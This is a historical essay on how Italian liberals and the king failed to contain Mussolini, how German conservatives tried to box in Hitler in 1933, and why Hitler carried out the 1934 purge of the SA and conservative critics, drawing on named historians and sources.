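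The allies got some of what they wanted. The treasury minister, Vincenzo Tangorra of the Popolari, promised to cut spending, hand the telephones to private firms and lower inheritance tax, according to the official record of the sitting, *Tornata di venerdì 17 novembre 1922* (Camera dei Deputati, 1922). The same day he introduced a bill that would give the government full powers to reorganise taxes and the administration without going back to parliament.

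Foot points out in *A Whiff of Grapeshot* (2023) that few people expected Mussolini to last. Giovanni Amendola, a liberal who later became one of Mussolini's main opponents, trusted the constitution and did not oppose the government in the confidence vote. In *Fascismo*, Breschi argues that the Fascists reached power mainly because liberals underestimated how revolutionary they were.

### The Nationalists and the Popolari

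The Fascists' partners first helped them drive the Socialists out of local government. Prefects had dissolved town councils after Fascist attacks, and these towns held new elections between September 1922 and the end of 1923. Liberals and some of the Popolari joined lists with the Fascists. In Bologna the Socialists could not put up candidates. In Reggio Emilia, which the Socialists had governed for 25 years, the only contest was between the Fascists and the Popolari, and the Fascists won.

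The Nationalists merged with the Fascist Party early in 1923, but as individuals they did better than any other partner. Luigi Federzoni, their minister in the first cabinet, took over the interior ministry in 1924, and Alfredo Rocco became minister of justice and drafted many of the dictatorship's laws.

The Popolari were in a harder position because their members disagreed about Mussolini. Sturzo wanted to keep the party independent, while its conservative wing, with growing sympathy from the Vatican, wanted to work with the Fascists. In April 1923 a party congress in Turin supported Sturzo and proportional representation. Mussolini then forced the party's remaining minister and its under-secretaries out of the government, while the liberal ministers stayed. Sturzo resigned as party leader in July under pressure from Fascists and conservative Catholics, shortly before the chamber voted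 on the electoral law.

### The Acerbo law

Giacomo Acerbo, a Fascist under-secretary, proposed to treat the whole country as a single constituency. The list with the most votes would receive two-thirds of the 535 seats, or 356, provided it had at least 25 per cent of the vote. The other lists would divide the remaining 179 seats in proportion to their votes. A party with 26 per cent of the vote could therefore hold almost twice as many seats as all the others combined.

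The cabinet approved the bill unanimously in June 1923, with the liberal ministers present. Giolitti chaired the parliamentary committee that examined the bill, which voted to let it proceed with eight of its 18 members against. Former prime minister Vittorio Emanuele Orlando wanted a stable majority and a return to normal constitutional life. Many other liberals wanted a place on Mussolini's list, which everyone expected to win. Most of the Popolari did not reject the principle but asked for a threshold of 40 per cent and a bonus of three-fifths.

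On 15 July the chamber voted by 235 to 139, with 77 abstentions, to take up the bill's articles. The Popolari deputies had meant to vote no, but Mussolini intervened at the last moment and they decided by 41 to 39 to abstain. Nine Catholic deputies voted yes, and the party expelled them. Amendola and the reformist Ivanoe Bonomi, another former prime minister, abstained. Adinolfi treats the Popolari as decisive, but that seems slightly too strong. If every abstainer had voted no, the motion would still have passed by 235 to 216, and if the nine rebels had also voted no, it would have passed by a single vote. Defeating it would have required liberal votes as well. On 21 July the bill passed by 223 to 123, with 200 deputies absent.

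A committee of five Fascists chose the 356 candidates for Mussolini's *Listone* (big list) from about 3,000 names. Salandra and Orlando accepted places on it. Of the candidates, including those elected on a second government list, 211 had a purely Fascist background and 136 came from the liberal groups, which supplied more than half the names in Sicily. Giolitti ran a separate list but did not yet oppose the government.

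In April 1924, after a violent campaign in which Fascist militiamen helped to keep order, the two government lists won 64.9 per cent of the vote and 374 seats. Strict proportionality would have given them about 347, so the bonus added fewer than 30 seats. The law had more effect on alliances, because a liberal outside the big list could compete only for the minority seats, while one on it owed his place to Mussolini's committee. Before the election the liberals and Popolari could have voted Mussolini out, but afterwards he had a majority even if every deputy outside his lists opposed him. The Left SRs had made much the same mistake when they helped close the Constituent Assembly.

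### From Matteotti's murder to the party ban

In the chamber on 30 May 1924, Giacomo Matteotti, leader of the reformist socialists, denounced the election as fraudulent and violent. Fascists kidnapped and killed him on 10 June. Mussolini denied ordering the murder, and historians have not found proof that he did. The Primo Levi Center's *The Course of Italian Reformism, 1890-1924* calls the crisis arguably the best chance Mussolini's opponents ever had to overthrow him.

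Most of the opposition, including the Popolari and Amendola's group, walked out of the chamber and waited for the king to dismiss Mussolini. The king preferred to wait for parliament, but the voters had just given Mussolini a majority in the chamber. That left the Senate to act against him, where the king appointed the members for life and liberals still had a majority. In June the senators, including the philosopher Benedetto Croce, voted confidence in the government by a wide margin. Two liberals, Alessandro Casati and Gino Sarrocchi, joined the cabinet on 1 July. Giolitti did not go into opposition until November, and Salandra moved against the government around the end of the year.

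On 3 January 1925 Mussolini told the chamber that he alone took responsibility for everything that had happened, and dared the deputies to impeach him, but they did not. Federzoni, the interior minister, ordered the prefects to shut down opposition groups and search their members' homes. The liberal ministers Casati and Sarrocchi resigned within days. That July a Fascist gang beat Amendola, a leader of the liberal opposition, so badly that he never recovered, and he died in exile in 1926.

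After a young man allegedly shot at Mussolini in Bologna on 31 October 1926, the cabinet dissolved every party except the Fascists. On 9 November the chamber expelled about 120 opposition deputies. The Fascists no longer had a partner party that could support or oppose these measures, but the king signed the decrees. Giolitti kept his seat and criticised the government until he died in 1928, though Di Scala notes that he could do little more.

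### What the king kept

A statute of December 1925 freed Mussolini from parliament by making him answerable to the king alone, which left the king as the only person who could still lawfully dismiss him. Officers swore loyalty to the king, and although Mussolini made himself minister for all three armed services in 1925, career officers continued to run them. The king also did not need a place on a Fascist electoral list to keep his position. The liberals' power had consisted of votes in the chamber, which they had given up in 1923 and 1924.

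Mussolini tried to weaken the king. In 1928 he gave the Grand Council of Fascism, the party's ruling body, a say in the succession to the throne. In 1938 parliament created a new rank for both men, which made Mussolini the king's equal in military rank, and in 1940 Mussolini took operational command of the armed forces for the war. The king resented the new rank but did not break with Mussolini.

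In July 1943 British and American troops landed in Sicily and bombers hit Rome. The king and several generals were already planning to remove Mussolini. Separately, Dino Grandi, a leading Fascist, put a motion to the Grand Council asking the king to take back command of the armed forces. It passed in the early hours of 25 July by 19 votes to 8, with one abstention. Federzoni and Acerbo voted for it. The vote had no legal force, but it gave the king the political cover he had lacked in 1924. When Mussolini visited him that afternoon, the king told him that Marshal Pietro Badoglio was the new prime minister, and military police arrested Mussolini as he left. The Fascist militia did not resist.

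The king had these powers all along, so they cannot explain why he waited more than twenty years to use them. Fascism had suited him while it succeeded, and had made him emperor of Ethiopia and king of Albania. He acted when Italy was losing the war, the generals wanted to get out of it and the Fascist leaders were divided. The king's survival did not by itself restrain Mussolini, since the king signed the racial laws against Italy's Jews in 1938 and let the country enter the war in 1940.

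After the arrest, the new government took until 3 September to sign an armistice, and Germany used those weeks to move in more troops. When the armistice became public on 8 September, the king and Badoglio fled south and left most of the army without clear orders. The Germans occupied northern and central Italy, deported some 600,000 Italian soldiers to camps, and freed Mussolini to head a puppet state. A court there condemned to death 18 of the 19 men who had voted against him, and five of them, including his son-in-law Galeazzo Ciano, were shot by firing squad in January 1944. The war in Italy lasted until the spring of 1945. The king abdicated in May 1946 to try to save the monarchy for his son, but in June Italians voted for a republic.

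## Why did German conservatives think they could control Hitler?

The German conservatives who made Adolf Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933 allowed him only two other Nazis in a cabinet of eleven. They expected to keep control of the army and the economy, and to keep the president's confidence. By early July their own party, the German National People's Party (the Nationalists), had voted to dissolve itself, and Hitler's was the only party left in Germany.

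President Paul von Hindenburg, an 85-year-old field marshal, could appoint chancellors and issue emergency decrees. No government had a majority in parliament, the Reichstag, so chancellors had ruled by his decrees since 1930. Franz von Papen, a Catholic nobleman, had been chancellor for half of 1932 and was still Hindenburg's favourite. Alfred Hugenberg, who owned newspapers and a film company, led the Nationalists. Franz Seldte led the Stahlhelm, a nationalist league of war veterans.

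### The bargain of January 1933

The conservatives wanted an authoritarian state that shut out the left, but they had few voters. In November 1932 the Nationalists won 8.8 per cent of the vote and the Nazis 33.1 per cent. The historian Peter Fritzsche, quoted in a New York Review of Books review of three books on Hitler's rise, says that the men around Hindenburg needed the Nazis to destroy the republic, and the Nazis needed them to get into power. The Nazis also looked like a weakening partner, because they had lost two million votes since July and were deep in debt.

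Hindenburg had twice refused to give Hitler the powers he demanded. In December General Kurt von Schleicher replaced Papen as chancellor, and Papen wanted revenge. On 4 January he met Hitler secretly at a banker's house in Cologne and proposed a joint government with himself as chancellor. Hitler insisted on being chancellor himself, but later that month he accepted for the first time that conservatives would hold many of the important ministries. The Reichstag was due to meet on 31 January and would probably have voted Schleicher out. Papen settled for the post of vice-chancellor.

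The idea of taming the Nazis by giving them office was older than this bargain. Beck and Jones, in *The Nazi Seizure of Power in Historical and Historiographical Perspective*, trace it to Schleicher, who did not want Hitler as chancellor but hoped that responsibility would moderate the Nazis as it had moderated the Social Democrats. The comparison was poor, because the Social Democrats had entered government to make parliament work and Hitler meant to abolish it. Giolitti had made the same misjudgment about the Italian Fascists in 1921.

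Papen knew how Hitler regarded people outside the Nazi movement. In a speech in August 1932, he said that Hitler had no right to treat them all as "free game". Prosecutors quoted this passage against Papen after the war, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Nuremberg Trial Defendants*. His lawyer replied that Nazis had already served in state governments without committing excesses. But the national government could intervene against a state minister, and no higher government could restrain a chancellor.

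### The safeguards

Theodor Duesterberg, who led the Stahlhelm with Seldte, opposed the plan. In a 1949 memoir he recalled that Hugenberg had tried to reassure him a few days before the appointment by saying that they were boxing Hitler in. Hugenberg pointed out that Hindenburg would remain president and commander of the armed forces, Papen would be vice-chancellor, Hugenberg himself would run the economy and Seldte would have the labour ministry.

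The cabinet had eight non-Nazi ministers and only three Nazis. Hitler had spent months refusing such an arrangement, so it was reasonable to see his consent as a defeat. But the eight did not act together. Ritthaler (1960), in *Eine Etappe auf Hitlers Weg zur ungeteilten Macht*, an edition of Hugenberg's papers on his fall, points out that Hugenberg was the only one of them who led a party and could threaten to withdraw it from the coalition. Most of the others were specialists or men whom Hindenburg trusted. Hitler had solemnly promised never to part with them, and Ritthaler suggests this may have made them feel obliged not to desert him.

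Hitler was to report to President Hindenburg only with Papen in the room, which was a stronger check than it may seem now. Hindenburg disliked Hitler and could dismiss him as chancellor, and three chancellors had fallen in eight months. Papen's lawyer emphasized the rule in his closing speech at Nuremberg, which Harvard Law School has published. But even he admitted that a vice-chancellor without a department could raise only general objections in cabinet, and that Papen's objections had achieved little. The rule was useful only while Hindenburg remained suspicious of Hitler, and he soon warmed to him. By the end of April, Hitler was seeing Hindenburg without Papen.

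The conservatives had good reason to think that the army, with about 100,000 men, would obey President Hindenburg against the Nazis. Its officers revered him, and he had picked the defence minister, General Werner von Blomberg, over Schleicher. But Blomberg favoured Hitler. Hugenberg tried and failed to install a Nationalist deputy beside Blomberg as a watchdog. Ritthaler heard in 1933 that three Nationalist deputies had asked Blomberg for help and that he had sharply refused to meddle in politics. The army made its own bargain with Hitler a year later.

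The Stahlhelm offered conservatives a large, disciplined force to counter the SA. But its leader, Seldte, broke with the Nationalists in March and April and removed Hitler's opponents from the league's leadership. On 22 June he forbade its members to belong to any party except the Nazi Party.

Hugenberg's position looked the most secure. He took the ministries of economics and agriculture, and ran the same departments in Prussia, when about six million Germans were out of work. His 51 deputies brought a parliamentary majority within reach. He hoped to revive farming and trade so visibly that nobody could move against him. Ritthaler calls this a bad miscalculation, since Nazi propagandists could ignore his small successes and credit the large ones to Hitler. Hugenberg's colleagues had also agreed to give him control of labour policy after the election, but he never received it.

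Most of these safeguards depended on Hindenburg. Papen's influence, the army's readiness to act and the survival of the coalition all required him to side with the conservatives against Hitler, so all three failed when he no longer wanted to. He was an especially poor protector for Hugenberg. Hindenburg had long kept Hugenberg out of office because he personally disliked him, according to the editors' introduction to *Die Deutschnationalen und die Zerstörung der Weimarer Republik* (Quaatz, 1989), the diary of Hugenberg's confidant Reinhold Quaatz.

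### What Papen and Hugenberg are supposed to have said

Writers often illustrate the conservatives' confidence with a few sayings that come from other people's recollections. The most doubtful is Papen's supposed remark to a critic, "We've hired him." Historians usually take it from the 1951 memoir of Lutz Schwerin von Krosigk, the finance minister, who served Hitler until 1945 and had good reason to direct attention to Papen.

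Ewald von Kleist-Schmenzin, a conservative landowner who argued against Hitler's appointment, seems to be the source for Papen's boast that within two months he would push Hitler so far into a corner that Hitler would squeak. The Nazis executed Kleist in 1945, and a journal published his notes on the negotiations in 1959. Kleist was close to the events but hostile to Papen, so he is a better witness to Papen's attitude than to his exact words. The New York Review of Books quotes the remark without a source and attributes it to both Papen and Hugenberg.

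Hugenberg is said to have regretted the alliance within a day. The Jerusalem Post's review of Timothy Ryback's *Takeover* (2024) repeats the story that he told a friend he had made "the biggest mistake of my life". A better-known version of the quote is the title of Jones (1992), *The greatest stupidity of my life*, an article on Hugenberg's part in forming the cabinet. The friend seems to have been Carl Goerdeler, the mayor of Leipzig, and the story reached print only after the war. It is plausible, because Hugenberg was still quarrelling with Hitler outside Hindenburg's office just before the ministers took their oaths. If he did say it, he was far from confident that the plan would work.

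### Why the Prussian police mattered more than the count of ministers

Both of Hitler's Nazi colleagues had posts connected with the police. Wilhelm Frick became national interior minister. Hermann Göring had no national department, but as acting interior minister of Prussia, where nearly three-fifths of Germans lived, he took command of its police. Papen thought he had guarded against this too, because as the national government's commissioner for Prussia he was Göring's superior there.

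The conservatives' cabinet majority could block laws, but Göring could give the Prussian police orders every day without a cabinet vote. To restrain him, Papen would have had to learn of each order, cancel it and persuade policemen to obey him instead. Göring replaced police chiefs with reliable men and in mid-February promised to protect officers who used their guns against enemies of the state. On 22 February he enrolled some 50,000 men from the SA, the SS (another Nazi force) and the Stahlhelm as auxiliary police. SA men could now arrest the people they had been fighting in the streets. The conservative ministers of finance and foreign affairs had no forces to send against them. Only the army was stronger, and neither Hindenburg nor Blomberg wanted to use it. Papen resigned as commissioner on 7 April, and Göring became Prussia's prime minister a few days later.

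### The fire, the election and the Enabling Act

Hitler had insisted on a new election, which Hugenberg resisted until Hitler promised that it would not change the cabinet. On the night of 27 February, six days before the vote, fire destroyed the Reichstag's chamber. Police caught a young Dutch communist, Marinus van der Lubbe, in the building, and historians still argue about whether he acted alone.

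The next day Hindenburg signed the Reichstag Fire Decree. It suspended freedom of speech, the press and assembly, let the police hold people without trial, and allowed the national government to take over the states. The preamble cited communist violence as the reason for these powers, but they applied to everybody. The conservative ministers accepted the decree because they too wanted to crush the communists.

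On 5 March the Nazis won 44 per cent of the vote and 288 of the 647 seats. Papen, Hugenberg and Seldte ran together as the Black-White-Red Battle Front, which Papen intended as a counterweight to the Nazis, and won 8 per cent and 52 seats. Hitler therefore needed his partners for a majority. But the Nationalists made their own votes unnecessary by helping to suppress the communists. The government kept the 81 communist deputies out of the chamber, and among the remaining 566 the Nazis outnumbered everybody else by ten.

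Hitler then asked for an Enabling Act, which would let the cabinet make laws for four years without the Reichstag or the president, even laws that departed from the constitution. Hugenberg and Heinrich Brüning, a former chancellor from the Catholic Centre Party, tried to add safeguards and failed. Papen's lawyer said that Otto Meissner, the president's state secretary, told the cabinet that Hindenburg need not be responsible for all these laws. Papen appealed to Hindenburg directly, without success.

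The Enabling Act needed the votes of two-thirds of the deputies present. On 23 March, with SA men in the building, it passed by 444 votes to 94. Only the Social Democrats voted against it, and 26 of their 120 deputies were in prison, in hiding or otherwise absent. The two government parties had 340 votes, about twenty too few. If every deputy had been present, the Centre could have defeated the act by joining the Social Democrats and communists in voting against it. With the communists absent, the Centre would also have needed the votes of its Bavarian sister party.

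Beck and Jones report that the Centre's leader, Ludwig Kaas, persuaded most of his deputies to vote for the Enabling Act, partly from fear of Nazi violence and partly because he thought all patriotic forces should unite. Hitler promised Kaas a letter confirming his assurances to the Centre, but it never arrived. According to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *How Hitler Created A Dictatorship in 53 Days*, the five deputies of the liberal State Party, among them the future West German president Theodor Heuss, hoped the act would bind Hitler to the existing legal system.

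### The order in which the parties fell

| Group | Date in 1933 | How it ended | Who went along |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communists | From 28 February | Police arrested thousands and the government barred the deputies | Hindenburg and the conservative ministers, who accepted the decree |
| Trade unions | 2 May | The SA occupied their offices and arrested leaders | Conservative ministers; union leaders had urged members to join Hitler's May Day rallies |
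| Social Democrats | 22 June | Frick banned the party | The Nationalists, who were busy denying any link with Marxists |
| Nationalists | 27 June | The party dissolved itself under threat | Hindenburg, Blomberg and the other conservative ministers |
| Centre | 5 July | The party dissolved itself after arrests and pressure | The Vatican, which was negotiating a treaty with Hitler |

Some of the victims helped with earlier steps, and several tried to save themselves by cooperating. The union leaders had distanced themselves from the Social Democrats that spring in the hope of keeping their organisations. The Centre Party voted for the Enabling Act and dissolved itself fifteen weeks later. Papen negotiated the treaty with the Vatican that protected Catholic associations and took priests out of party politics. A former aide testified that Papen expected the treaty to bind Hitler, but the regime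 soon ignored its protections. The smaller parties had also dissolved themselves by early July, and on 14 July a law made the Nazis the only legal party.

### How the Nationalists came to dissolve themselves

The Enabling Act gave the Nationalists some protection because the cabinet's new powers would lapse if a different government replaced it. Ritthaler argues that a one-party cabinet might have counted as different. Hindenburg would have had the main say in whether it did. So Hitler needed the Nationalists to disappear without a public quarrel.

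From late March, Nazis harassed Nationalists around the country. A few weeks later Hitler asked Hugenberg to merge the two parties, and Hugenberg politely refused. Nazi officials then obstructed his ministries while Nazi newspapers attacked him. He responded by handing the party to a deputy and concentrating on economic policy.

In June Hugenberg went to an economic conference in London and submitted a memorandum that recommended giving Germany colonies and land for settlement. Foreign newspapers took the memorandum as proof of German designs on Russia, and the German delegation disowned it as his private opinion. While he was abroad, several prominent Nationalists went over to Hitler. On 21 June the authorities dissolved the party's youth and defence leagues throughout Germany, claiming that communists and Social Democrats had infiltrated them. That same day Hitler assured Hugenberg that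 he wanted to keep the pact of 30 January.

Hugenberg now tried his remaining safeguards. He sent a former party leader, Oskar Hergt, to Hindenburg's son, who made it clear the president would prefer the Nationalists to fall into line. On 23 June Hugenberg asked the cabinet to support him over the London affair, but the conservative ministers sided with Hitler. He decided to resign but told only a few colleagues. When the party's leaders met on 26 June and sent for him, he stayed away. They authorised one of their deputies, Axel von Freytagh-Loringhoven, to sound out Frick.

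Hugenberg took his resignation to Hitler at midday on 27 June. Hitler urged him to dissolve the party and stay on as a minister. When Hugenberg refused, Hitler warned that thousands of Nationalist officials would lose their jobs and that the fight would be over in three days. By then Freytagh had agreed terms with Frick, including a promise not to persecute party members. The party's executive accepted them that evening. Freytagh gave the vote as 56 to 4, while Hugenberg remembered that eight to ten of the sixty to eighty people present had voted with him against the deal.

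Hugenberg had a reputation to repair when he gave Ritthaler these papers in 1948. But Freytagh, who had taken the opposite side in the party, recalled Hitler's threat to the officials in nearly the same words. Ritthaler doubts that a last stand would have stopped Hitler, though it might have shown more Germans his methods.

### Was containment ever possible?

Most historians of January 1933 agree that Hitler's appointment as chancellor was avoidable. According to Beck and Jones, Henry Turner's *Hitler's Thirty Days to Power* blames a small circle of men for it and argues that Schleicher could still have prevented it after 4 January by acting decisively. Ryback's *Takeover* shows Hitler's schemes failing until the last days of the month. On this view, a few different decisions would have kept Hitler from becoming chancellor.

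Other historians stress what the conservatives wanted. Ian Kershaw, in the first volume of his biography of Hitler (1998), gives more weight to their determination to be rid of democracy than to Hitler's skill. Benjamin Carter Hett, in *The Death of Democracy*, argues that the right created the deadlock itself by trying to shut more than half of Germans out of politics, which ruled out the other solutions and made Hitler appear to be the only one.

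These accounts mainly explain Hitler's appointment, not whether anyone could have contained him afterwards. The conservatives made avoidable mistakes when they gave Göring the Prussian police, agreed to the election and let the communists' seats lapse. Hugenberg also had good reason not to trust Hitler as an ally. *Alfred Hugenberg at the Founding of the Harzburg Front in Bad Harzburg*, from German History in Documents and Images, describes how Hugenberg tried to unite the right under his own leadership in 1931, while Hitler used the rally to show off the Nazis' strength and refused to commit to anything. But the conservatives made their worst decisions, accepting the fire decree and the attack on the unions, because they wanted the left destroyed. By the time they needed help themselves, the people who might have resisted with them were in prison. Men with different aims might have contained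 Hitler, but these men were unlikely to use their safeguards while he was attacking their enemies.

In *How Democracies Die* (2018), the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt argue that established politicians who face a crisis or a popular outsider often ally with the outsider, believing that they can control him, and he then escapes their control. They cite Italy and Germany, among other cases, and advise parties to support their usual opponents if that is what it takes to keep extremists out of power. Their best-known examples ended in dictatorship, which may make such alliances look more hopeless than they are.

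Established politicians can break off such an alliance in time, as conservatives did in Finland. They had courted the Lapua Movement, a violent anti-communist group, which helped Pehr Evind Svinhufvud become president in 1931. When its followers took up arms against the government a year later, Svinhufvud ordered them to go home, and the army stood by him.

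## Why did Hitler kill his own followers and conservative critics in 1934?

In a purge that Hitler ordered, his police and the SS killed about ninety people between 30 June and 2 July 1934. They shot the SA leader Ernst Röhm and many of his commanders, as well as two generals and two of Vice-Chancellor Papen's closest aides. When President Hindenburg died a month later, Hitler took over the presidency with the army's support.

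### What the SA had done for Hitler

The SA began in 1920 as a squad that guarded Nazi meetings in Munich and broke up those of other parties. Röhm, then an army captain, supplied it with weapons from hidden stores he controlled in Bavaria. The historian Longerich (2024) explains in *Abrechnung* ("Reckoning"), a book on the killings, that Röhm and Hitler disagreed early on about what the SA was for. Röhm saw it as the core of a wider soldiers' movement, with himself as Hitler's equal. Hitler wanted an auxiliary force that took orders from him and helped with the party's propaganda.

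Röhm gave up the SA leadership in 1925 and later went to Bolivia as a military instructor. After the Berlin SA revolted against the party in 1930, Hitler asked Röhm to return, largely because the SA's officers respected him. Röhm therefore had his own following, although Hitler kept the title of supreme SA leader.

Over the next two years SA men fought the Nazis' opponents in the streets, and by the end of the republic the violence was close to civil war. In 1933 they helped crush the communists and the trade unions. But that July, with every other party gone, Hitler declared the revolution over, because he now wanted good relations with the civil service, business and the army. The SA lost its leading role and got no new one, according to German History in Documents and Images.

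The SA kept growing, partly by absorbing the Stahlhelm, and by mid-1934 it had nearly three million members, against the army's 100,000. The comparison exaggerates the SA's strength, since most of its members had little training and no military weapons. Many were unemployed and had expected jobs or land from the great estates, and some began beating up passers-by and even foreign diplomats.

SA leaders talked of a "second revolution" to finish the first. It is unclear how much Röhm meant by this. His biographer Eleanor Hancock notes in *The Purge of the SA Reconsidered* (2011) that he told foreign diplomats in April 1934 that the Nazi revolution was "a process of ideological education".

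Early in 1934 Röhm sent Blomberg, the defence minister, a memorandum proposing that the SA take over as the country's land force and that the army train men for it. On 28 February Hitler called both sides together, ruled in the army's favour and made Röhm sign a pledge to accept this. After Hitler left, Röhm called him a "ridiculous corporal". Viktor Lutze, one of the SA commanders present, reported the remark.

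### What the others wanted in the spring of 1934

The army's leaders wanted the army to remain Germany's only armed force and to expand by recruiting from the SA. In February, before Hitler had ruled on Röhm's proposal, Blomberg tried to earn Hitler's support by putting the Nazi eagle on army uniforms and extending to soldiers the law that barred Jews from the civil service.

Heinrich Himmler led the SS, which was still formally part of the SA, and wanted to be free of Röhm. Göring, by now prime minister of Prussia, saw Röhm as a rival. On 20 April Göring gave Himmler control of the Gestapo, Prussia's secret police, and Himmler put his deputy Reinhard Heydrich in charge of it. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's encyclopedia article *Röhm Purge*, the three men worked together to turn Hitler against Röhm, and planted rumours and evidence that Röhm was planning a coup.

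Papen's own staff had become a small centre of opposition. Edgar Jung, a lawyer, wrote his speeches, and Herbert von Bose ran his press office. They hoped Hindenburg would declare martial law and use the army against the SA, which would also have given conservatives a chance to curb Hitler. On 17 June, at the University of Marburg, Papen delivered a speech written by Jung that attacked the regime's lawlessness and the talk of a second revolution. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, stopped newspapers from printing it. Papen threatened to resign. According to Papen, Hitler calmed him by promising that they would go to see Hindenburg together. Hitler went alone on 21 June, and the police arrested Jung a few days later.

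Jung and Bose were relying on Hindenburg and the army, as Hugenberg had the year before. But Blomberg only wanted the SA out of the way, and Hitler could give him that without losing any power.

Hitler's main concern was to secure the presidency for himself. Hindenburg was dying, and his successor would inherit command of the armed forces and the power to dismiss the chancellor. Only the generals could still have stopped Hitler from taking the office. When Hitler visited Hindenburg on 21 June, Blomberg reportedly told him that the president would hand power to the army unless Hitler dealt with the SA. Some older histories also say that Blomberg had explicitly promised Hitler the presidency two months earlier in return for suppressing the SA. No record of such a deal survives, and it may not have been necessary, because each side could see what the other wanted.

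Hitler still hesitated for weeks. Röhm was one of his few friends, and breaking the SA would leave him only the much smaller SS to counter the generals.

### 30 June to 2 July

General Werner von Fritsch, the army's commander, put the troops on alert on 25 June. Göring, Himmler and Blomberg had agreed that the SS would act against the SA with logistical support from the army, according to German History in Documents and Images. The army supplied weapons to the Leibstandarte, Hitler's SS bodyguard, and lorries to take it to Munich. This let the generals get rid of the SA's leaders without ordering soldiers to shoot them. The German Officers' League expelled Röhm, and on 29 June Blomberg wrote in the Nazi Party's newspaper that the army stood behind Hitler.

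Röhm was on sick leave at Bad Wiessee, a lake resort south of Munich. On 28 June Hitler ordered the SA's senior leaders by telephone to meet him there at 11 a.m. on the 30th. He flew to Munich before dawn on the 30th and tore the insignia off August Schneidhuber, the SA man who ran the city's police. Then he drove to Bad Wiessee with a small escort, without waiting for the Leibstandarte, and arrested Röhm in his hotel room at about 6:30 a.m.

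Kempka (1954), one of Hitler's drivers, described the next few hours in a memoir. The prisoners sat in the hotel's laundry room while Hitler's staff looked for a bus. Then a lorry full of SA men drove into the yard, and Hitler, who had few men with him, talked them into leaving.

At about ten Goebbels telephoned Göring in Berlin with the code word *Kolibri* (hummingbird), and Göring sent out his squads. SS and Gestapo men occupied Papen's office, shot Bose there and put Papen under house arrest. Others killed the former chancellor Kurt von Schleicher and his wife at their home, and Gregor Strasser in a Gestapo cell. In Munich that evening an SS firing squad shot Schneidhuber and five other SA leaders in the yard of Stadelheim prison. In Silesia some SS men used the purge to settle private quarrels, and one officer had a city clerk killed over a building permit.

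Hitler put off a decision about Röhm until 1 July. Then Theodor Eicke, the commandant of the Dachau concentration camp, and his adjutant left a pistol in Röhm's cell and gave him ten minutes to shoot himself. When he did not, they shot him. The killings ended the next day.

| Group | Main victims | Earlier relations with Hitler |
|---|---|---|
| The SA | Röhm; Schneidhuber; Edmund Heines, who commanded in Silesia; Karl Ernst, who commanded in Berlin | Gave him a private army |
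| Papen's circle | Jung; Bose; Erich Klausener, a Catholic lay leader and ministry official | Jung and Bose worked for his coalition partner; Klausener had directed police action against the Nazis before 1933 |
| Generals | Schleicher; Ferdinand von Bredow, his associate | Schleicher was chancellor before him |
| Former Nazis | Strasser, who ran the party's organisation until December 1932 | Resigned after Schleicher offered him a place in government |
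| Old enemies | Gustav von Kahr, former head of the Bavarian government | Helped to defeat his attempted coup in Munich in 1923 |

Strasser, Schleicher and Kahr had little power left by 1934. Hitler had all three killed in revenge, but he also wanted Schleicher and Strasser gone because a conservative government might have brought them back. SS men also shot Willi Schmid, a music critic they had mistaken for someone else.

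### How many people died

Longerich counts 90 dead, 76 of them in Munich, Berlin and Silesia. Scholars have identified 90 victims by name, but the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum puts the likely total at around 100. *The Purge of the SA Reconsidered* traces the figure 90 to a list that Otto Gritschneder, a Munich lawyer, published in 1993, and cites an earlier count of 85 by the journalist Heinz Höhne. Kershaw's biography of Hitler also gives 85 names, only 50 of them SA men.

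Hitler admitted to 77 deaths, the number on a secret Gestapo list. Higher figures have weaker support. German exiles in Paris claimed 401 deaths in a 1934 book but named only 116 people, and the foreign press listed several living men as dead. A figure of more than a thousand came up at a trial in Munich in 1957. The killers destroyed most of their papers, so historians depend heavily on testimony from trials held about twenty years later. A few victims may still be unknown, but probably not hundreds.

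### Was Röhm planning a coup?

The regime claimed that Röhm had been about to seize power with Schleicher's help and French support. Historians agree that this was false, and Longerich calls it an exceptionally brazen and clumsy lie. Röhm had sent the whole SA on leave for July. Ernst, who the regime said was to lead the rising in Berlin, was about to board a ship for his honeymoon when the police arrested him. The other commanders were travelling to Bad Wiessee because Hitler had told them to. Some SA men died shouting "Heil Hitler", thinking that the SS had rebelled against him.

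Some evidence could be made to look like a plot. Friends of Schleicher had indiscreetly passed around a list for a new cabinet with Röhm as defence minister. One SA leader in Pomerania told his men that they would march against the army once Hindenburg was dead. On the night of 29 June thousands of SA men marched through Munich because they had heard that the army was moving against them, but their commanders sent them home. A violent clash between the SA and the army was quite possible after Hindenburg's death. But none of this amounted to a plan to overthrow Hitler, and Röhm had done nothing comparable to the Left SRs' murder of the German ambassador in 1918.

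It is unclear whether Hitler believed that Röhm was planning a coup. USHMM states that he knew Röhm had no such plan. But Himmler and Heydrich had spent weeks producing false reports, including one that France had paid Röhm twelve million marks, and Hitler may have persuaded himself that they were partly true.

### How the conservatives and the army responded

On 3 July the cabinet passed a one-sentence law that legalised the killings as emergency defence of the state. Franz Gürtner, the conservative justice minister, drafted it and later stopped local prosecutors who tried to bring the killers to court. Blomberg thanked Hitler on the cabinet's behalf. Ten days later Hitler told the Reichstag that he had given the order to shoot and had in that hour been the "supreme judge of the German people". In Longerich's view, Hitler was claiming the right to have anybody killed without explanation.

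A telegram in Hindenburg's name congratulated Hitler on his courage. Göring said at Nuremberg that Hindenburg had never seen it and that the Nazis had written it. Either way, Hindenburg took no action against Hitler, and the conservatives had no other protector.

Papen was under house arrest for about three days and never criticised the regime in public again. On 14 July he wrote to thank Hitler for crushing the second revolution, although Hitler's men had just killed two of Papen's closest aides. Later that month Austrian Nazis murdered Chancellor Engelbert Dollfuss in a failed coup, and Hitler sent Papen to Vienna as his envoy. The appointment removed Papen from the cabinet and gave the regime a respectable Catholic representative in Austria.

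Most army officers approved of the purge, even though it had killed two generals and the wife of one of them, Schleicher. General Walther von Reichenau, Blomberg's closest adviser, publicly supported the story that Schleicher had been a traitor. An inquiry would have exposed the weapons and lorries that the army had provided for the purge. Kurt von Hammerstein, the army's previous commander, and the elderly Field Marshal August von Mackensen were among the few who protested, and campaigned to clear the dead men's names. In January 1935 Hitler told a closed meeting that the two generals had been shot in error. The newspapers did not report this admission, but it satisfied the officers.

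Erwin Planck, a retired captain and former senior official under Papen and Schleicher, is said to have warned Fritsch that he would sooner or later meet the same fate if he did nothing.

### One purge against two sets of allies

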